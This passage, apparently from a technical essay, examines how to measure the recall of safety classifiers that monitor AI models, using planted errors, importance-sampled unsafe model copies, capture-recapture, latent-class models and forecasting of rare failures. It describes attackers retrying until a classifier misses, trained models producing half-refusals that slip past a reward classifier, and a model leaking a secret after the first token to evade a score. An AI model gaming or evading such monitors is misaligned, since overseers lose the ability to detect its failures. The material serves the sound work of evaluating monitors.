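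The certificates also don't cover attackers who keep trying. In one experiment, the attacker could send many altered versions of each of 30 attacks and succeeded if the classifier passed any of them. With instructions from an ordinary optimisation method, the classifier had missed 37 per cent of single attacks on the test set, but 80 per cent of the attacks succeeded when the attacker could send 40 versions of each. With instructions certified at 10 per cent, no more than 7 per cent succeeded even with 100 versions, although the certificate doesn't guarantee this.

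### Planting errors in matched pairs

A classifier can catch every planted failure by flagging nearly everything. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, guards against this by comparing each planted failure with a harmless original. She began with 193 correct runs in which AI agents, or scripts standing in for them, retrieved and updated electronic health records. She made 416 copies, each with one planted error, such as a tenfold overdose, the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory test. Six language models acted as classifiers and judged the originals and copies separately.

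Her main measure is the share of faulty copies flagged minus the share of originals flagged, which is Youden's J (r − α) measured on matched pairs. The table averages over the six classifiers, which had instructions to look for errors step by step.

| What the classifier saw | J, for errors that left the final answer unchanged | Most dangerous errors missed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
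| The task and the final answer | −0.01 | 21% | 54% |
| The agent's actions as well | 0.46 | 0% | 39% |
| The record system's responses as well | 0.81 | 3% | 7% |

All 12 of the most dangerous errors in the first row left the final answer unchanged, so the classifiers received the same text with and without the error. They flagged 79 per cent of these errors, but the errors can't have caused the flags. A test that used only planted failures would have put the classifiers' recall at 0.79.

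The table also shows that recall depends on the information the classifier receives, but more information doesn't always improve it. When Ghafouri added the agent's reasoning, the classifiers became worse at detecting that the agent had reported a wrong value, perhaps because the reasoning made the value look plausible.

A combination of the language models and a rule-based checker with access to the full record caught 97 per cent of the planted errors. It would probably catch a smaller share of the errors that agents make by themselves, because the checker tests for the right patient, the right dose and the required laboratory tests, and the planted errors are largely of these kinds. Neither the checker's tests nor the planted errors would include a kind of error that nobody thought of.

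### Letting an unsafe copy of the model write the failures

Failures written by people may differ from those the model would produce. A tester could get closer to the model's own failures by taking them from an unsafe copy of the model, like the one Angell and colleagues built for importance sampling. The procedure has five steps.

1. Alter the model so that it fails often, and draw a sample of outputs from the altered copy.
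2. Have people label every output, including those that the classifier doesn't flag.
3. Give each failure a weight, equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.
4. Add up the weights of the failures that the classifier flagged.
5. Divide by the total weight of all the failures.

The result estimates recall on the original model's failures, which can differ greatly from recall on the copy's failures. In an invented example, people find 400 failures among 1,000 outputs from the copy.

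| | Failures in the sample | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 360 | 10⁻⁶ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Missed | 40 | 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻³ |

The classifier catches 90 per cent of the copy's failures. But the original model is much more likely to produce the failures that the classifier misses, so the classifier catches about 8 per cent of the original's failures (3.6 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 4.36 × 10⁻³).

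This could happen if the copy mostly gives blatantly harmful answers, while the original's rare failures are half-refusals. Lee and colleagues found such half-refusals when they trained a model with the WildGuard classifier as its reward. One of their two reference classifiers detected a rise in harm that WildGuard missed. Most of the responses behind the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. The other reference classifier labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe.

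The same labels also give an estimate of the failure probability p without using the classifier. Dividing the total weight of all failures by the 1,000 outputs gives about 4.4 × 10⁻⁶. Measuring recall is still worthwhile if the tester wants to use the classifier on many more outputs than people can read. Labelling the 1,000 outputs would take about eight hours at half a minute each.

Because the weights are unequal, the recall estimate is less certain than it would be with 400 equally weighted failures. The standard formula for effective sample size (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares) gives about 47. One more missed failure with a weight of 0.1 would lower the estimated recall from 8 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

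The weakest assumption is that the copy produces every important kind of failure often enough to appear in the sample. Angell and colleagues require the copy to give some probability to every output that the original could produce, and mixing the two models guarantees this. But a failure that the copy produces once in a trillion outputs meets this requirement and will almost certainly be missing from a sample of 1,000, so the estimate can't show whether the classifier would catch it.

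The way the copy is made also limits what it can reveal. Angell and colleagues need examples of a behaviour before they can build a copy that shows it. They have done this for refusals, and for flattering users and inventing facts in response to ordinary questions, but it would be much harder for a kind of failure no one has seen. The classifier helped to tune the copy in their experiments, but it shouldn't when the aim is to find its misses, because they would then be scarce in the sample.

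Angell and colleagues' main experiments supply the weights that this method needs, but not the human labels.

### Estimating the misses from an overlap

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then making another. If a tenth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. This is called capture–recapture, and it works in the same way with two classifiers. Suppose that classifier A catches n_A failures, classifier B catches n_B, and both catch m. If A catches the same share of B's failures as of all failures, the total number is

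N ≈ n_A n_B ÷ m.

People have to confirm that the flagged outputs are failures, but they don't have to read any unflagged ones.

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses the method on 2,000 sampled prediction markets. A keyword search flagged 49 of them, a search by meaning flagged 56, and both flagged 30, so the searches found 75 different markets. With a correction for small samples, the formula gives a total of about 91 (95 per cent interval 78 to 104), which would mean that both searches missed about 16. The paper treats this estimate as a diagnostic rather than a true total, because it is too low if the two searches tend to miss the same markets.

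Lee and colleagues' comparison of harm classifiers shows how serious that problem can be. It used 267 responses that people had already labelled harmful, so the right answer is known. In the table, a classifier "passed" a failure if it confidently called the response safe, and "caught" it if it flagged the response or was unsure enough to send it to a stronger model. The counts are based on the assumption that the overlap of 15 was counted in the same way as the totals of 30 and 29. This is consistent with the overlap of about three that Lee and colleagues would expect if the errors were independent.

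| | Llama-Guard-3 caught | Llama-Guard-3 passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev caught | 223 | 14 | 237 |
| Jev passed | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 238 | 29 | 267 |

A tester without the human labels would know only that the classifiers caught 237 and 238 failures, with 223 in common, for a total of 252 different failures. The formula gives 237 × 238 ÷ 223, or about 253, so the tester would estimate about one shared miss, when there were actually 15. The 95 per cent interval ends at about 255, well below the true total of 267. Pairing Jev with WildGuard gives almost the same result, with an estimate of about one shared miss when there were actually 16.

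The reason is easier to see if we rewrite the formula to give the number of shared misses directly:

(caught only by A) × (caught only by B) ÷ (caught by both) = 14 × 15 ÷ 223 ≈ 0.9.

The calculation doesn't include the real number of failures that both classifiers missed. If they had missed the same 1,500 failures instead of the same 15, the tester would have the same counts and get the same estimate.

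The estimate is less misleading for a single classifier. Jev caught 223 of Llama-Guard-3's 238 failures, which suggests a recall of 94 per cent, but its true recall was 89 per cent. The estimated miss rate is a little over half the true one because Llama-Guard-3 caught half of the failures that Jev missed. The estimate is dangerous when a developer runs both classifiers and wants to know how many failures both miss.

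### Why independence is hard to get

Two classifiers can miss the same failures even if neither resembles the other, because some failures are harder to recognise. Suppose that half of 1,000 failures are obvious and both classifiers always catch them. The other half are subtle, and each classifier independently catches 20 per cent of these. Each then catches 600 failures, and both catch 520. The formula gives a total of 692 failures, about 12 of them missed by both classifiers, but both actually miss 320.

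The formula would work if the tester could separate the subtle failures from the rest. Each classifier catches 100 of the subtle failures and both catch 20, which gives 100 × 100 ÷ 20 = 500, the correct total. But the tester has to sort failures by how hard they are for the classifiers to detect, and the hardest ones may include some that neither classifier ever catches.

When errors overlap in this way, the estimated total is too low and the implied recall is too high. The method can therefore still show that A has low recall if B catches many failures that A misses. But if A catches everything that B does, A may be excellent or may miss the same failures as B.

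More capable models don't necessarily solve this. In Lee and colleagues' data, Jev confidently passed ten responses that the final human labels marked as harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-oss each caught one, and it was the same one. The sample is small, and none of the ten was judged harmful by both human labellers, so some may not be real failures.

Different designs don't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested three ordinary language models on 84 tasks that a decision model had confidently got wrong. A decision model chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. The language models repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. The tasks involved judging qualities such as grammar and coherence, so the rate may not apply to harm. One possible explanation in the paper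 is that the wording of the criterion, applied to the text, points clearly to one answer, so all the models choose it and are all wrong when the human label differs.

If that explanation is right, two classifiers that apply the same criterion to the same text will share errors even if they work differently internally. A detector that uses other evidence is more likely to be independent. In Ghafouri's experiment, the benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory test, although a check of the agent's actions could reveal the omission.

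A second classifier can also make the first look worse than it is. Jev passed some responses that another classifier, Qwen3Guard, flagged, but human labels confirmed few of them as harmful. Counting every such disagreement as a miss would have overstated Jev's misses about sevenfold. Without human confirmation, an estimate of misses based on the overlap between two classifiers can therefore be too high or too low.

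### Estimating error rates without any labels

Latent-class models are designed to estimate the classifiers' error rates without people confirming the flags. The latent, or hidden, class is whether each output is really harmful. Hui and Walter published the standard version for medical tests in 1980.

With two classifiers, each output is flagged by both, by only the first, by only the second, or by neither. The shares of outputs in these four groups add up to one, so they provide only three independent numbers. That is too few to solve for the five unknowns, which are the failure probability p, the two recalls and the two false-positive rates.

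Hui and Walter add a second population with a different failure probability. This gives six numbers and only six unknowns, because the classifiers' error rates have to be the same in both populations. If the classifiers also err independently, the equations have a solution. For example, the chance that both flag an output is

p r_A r_B + (1 − p) α_A α_B,

and each population has its own version of this equation with its own p. Swapping the labels "harmful" and "harmless" also solves the equations, but a tester can rule that out by assuming that the classifiers flag failures more often than harmless outputs.

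For rare failures, a tester might use ordinary conversations as one population and responses to jailbreaks as the other. The ordinary conversations contain almost no failures, so they reveal the detectors' false-positive rates but almost nothing about recall, which has to be estimated from the jailbreak responses. This amounts to planting failures without labelling them, and the recall estimate applies to ordinary failures only if they are as easy to detect as those in the jailbreak responses.

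The model is also very sensitive to shared false positives. Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ in ordinary conversations, and two classifiers each have a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.001. If their errors are independent, both will flag the same harmless output about once in a million outputs. If a tenth of each classifier's false positives are shared, they will both do so about once in 10,000. The model attributes the extra agreement to real failures and estimates p at about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, more than 100 times too high.

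Shared misses cause the opposite error. If both classifiers always pass some kind of failure, those outputs look the same as harmless ones. Adding a third classifier gives seven equations for seven unknowns in a single population, and adding more gives spare equations that can reveal some kinds of dependence. But no analysis of flags alone can distinguish a harmless output from a failure that every classifier passes.

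### Reports from outside

People who suffer or notice the effects of a failure can also detect it. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Hugging Face's evidence was the intrusion's effect on its systems, which is very different from the agent outputs a classifier reads. Two language models reading the same text are likely to lack this kind of independence.

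The order of events shows that outsiders can notice a failure before its developer has identified the source, but it doesn't by itself show that a classifier missed anything. A classifier may have flagged some of the agents' actions without anyone following up, or it may not have been checking those actions. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and only harmful actions that the classifier checked and failed to flag count against its recall.

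Even a confirmed miss would provide little information about the rate. A classifier with 95 per cent recall would miss a given failure one time in 20, so at the 5 per cent significance level a single miss rules out only recalls above 95 per cent. Estimating p would also require knowing how many outputs the agents produced, how many failures the developer caught and how many failures no one noticed.

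A developer could estimate a rate from a collection of reports if it had stored the classifier's verdict on every output. Suppose outsiders report 20 confirmed failures, 12 of which the classifier had flagged. Its recall on reported failures is then about 60 per cent, with a standard error of 11 points. If people had confirmed 900 flagged failures, the capture–recapture estimate of all failures would be 900 × 20 ÷ 12, or 1,500.

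Outside reports can be used to estimate the classifier's recall only if it records its verdicts without acting on them. If it blocks what it flags, outsiders will see only the failures it missed, even if its recall is 99.9 per cent. Failures are also more likely to be reported if a victim notices them. A company may discover a break-in, but someone who asks for help with a weapon and gets it is unlikely to report it. Recall could therefore be high on reported failures but close to zero on successful misuse.

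### Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

If no one can observe the rarest failures, a tester might study commoner ones and extend the trend. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this for the probability of a bad output. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p_x that the model responds with the behaviour of interest. They then convert it to a score,

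ψ = −log(−log p_x),

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. The line relates a prompt's score to the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is, so they can extend it to prompts too rare to appear in the test.

For instance, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000.

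Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the right answer 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time.

The method relies on a rule to decide whether an output shows the behaviour, and it does not check that rule. Most of the experiments used the probability of one fixed sentence, or of a telling keyword in it, and another measure counted outputs that contained the keyword anywhere. These measures are easy to compute but make obvious classification errors. They can miss an answer that gives the same instructions in other words, and a keyword match can flag a safety warning. A forecast from such a measure extends q to rarer prompts and carries over the rule's misses.

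Angell and colleagues replaced these measures with their own estimates of the probability of a harmful answer. They used 30 per cent of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the rest, and the prediction was fairly accurate. But the same classifier labelled the answers in both groups, so a forecast that matched its flags could still be wrong about actual failures.

Extrapolation also tends to underestimate failures when deployment contains a kind of prompt that the test doesn't, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They tested eleven language models on real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. They propose fine-tuning the model until its failures follow the line used for the forecast. In a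 game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecasting error by a factor of about 60.

Schwarzer and Niekum also ran a check that comes close to measuring recall. Their risk score depends only on the first token of a reply, so a model could lower it by revealing the password later in the reply. Before fine-tuning, a four-billion-parameter model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies, 170 of them only after the first token. A classifier given only the first token would have missed at least 44 per cent of the leaks. After fine-tuning, the model leaked the password in none of the sampled replies, so in this case the lower score did reflect a safer model. They still recommend checking trained models with measurements not used in training.

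A tester could apply the same idea to recall, measuring it repeatedly as training makes failures rarer. Some data come from training runs by Lee and colleagues, who rewarded models for responses that Jev rated safe and used Qwen3Guard to determine which were really harmful. Each cell gives the figure for the first 50 training steps and then for steps 150 to 299.

| Model | Share of responses to harmful prompts that were harmful | Share of the harmful responses that Jev confidently passed |
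|---|---|---|
| Llama, first run | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% |
| Llama, second run | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% |
| Qwen, with an added reward for helpfulness | 14.1% → 1.3% | 7.2% → 2.5% |

The share that Jev passed rose in nine of the eleven runs of this type, which suggests that recall falls as failures become rarer. But the size of the change varies too much to extrapolate to a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. Of the three changes in the last column, only the second Llama run's is too large for sampling error to explain.

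Qwen3Guard's false positives may explain the apparent rise in Jev's miss rate. Most of the responses that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard flagged were harmless according to the human labels. If Qwen3Guard wrongly flags about the same number of responses throughout training, those false positives make up a growing share of its flags as the real failures disappear. Jev would correctly pass them, and its miss rate would appear to rise even if its recall stayed the same.

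Better labels would settle that question but wouldn't make the extrapolation safe. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common inputs can predict the rare scores. The same limit applies to estimating a classifier's recall on rare inputs from its recall on common ones.
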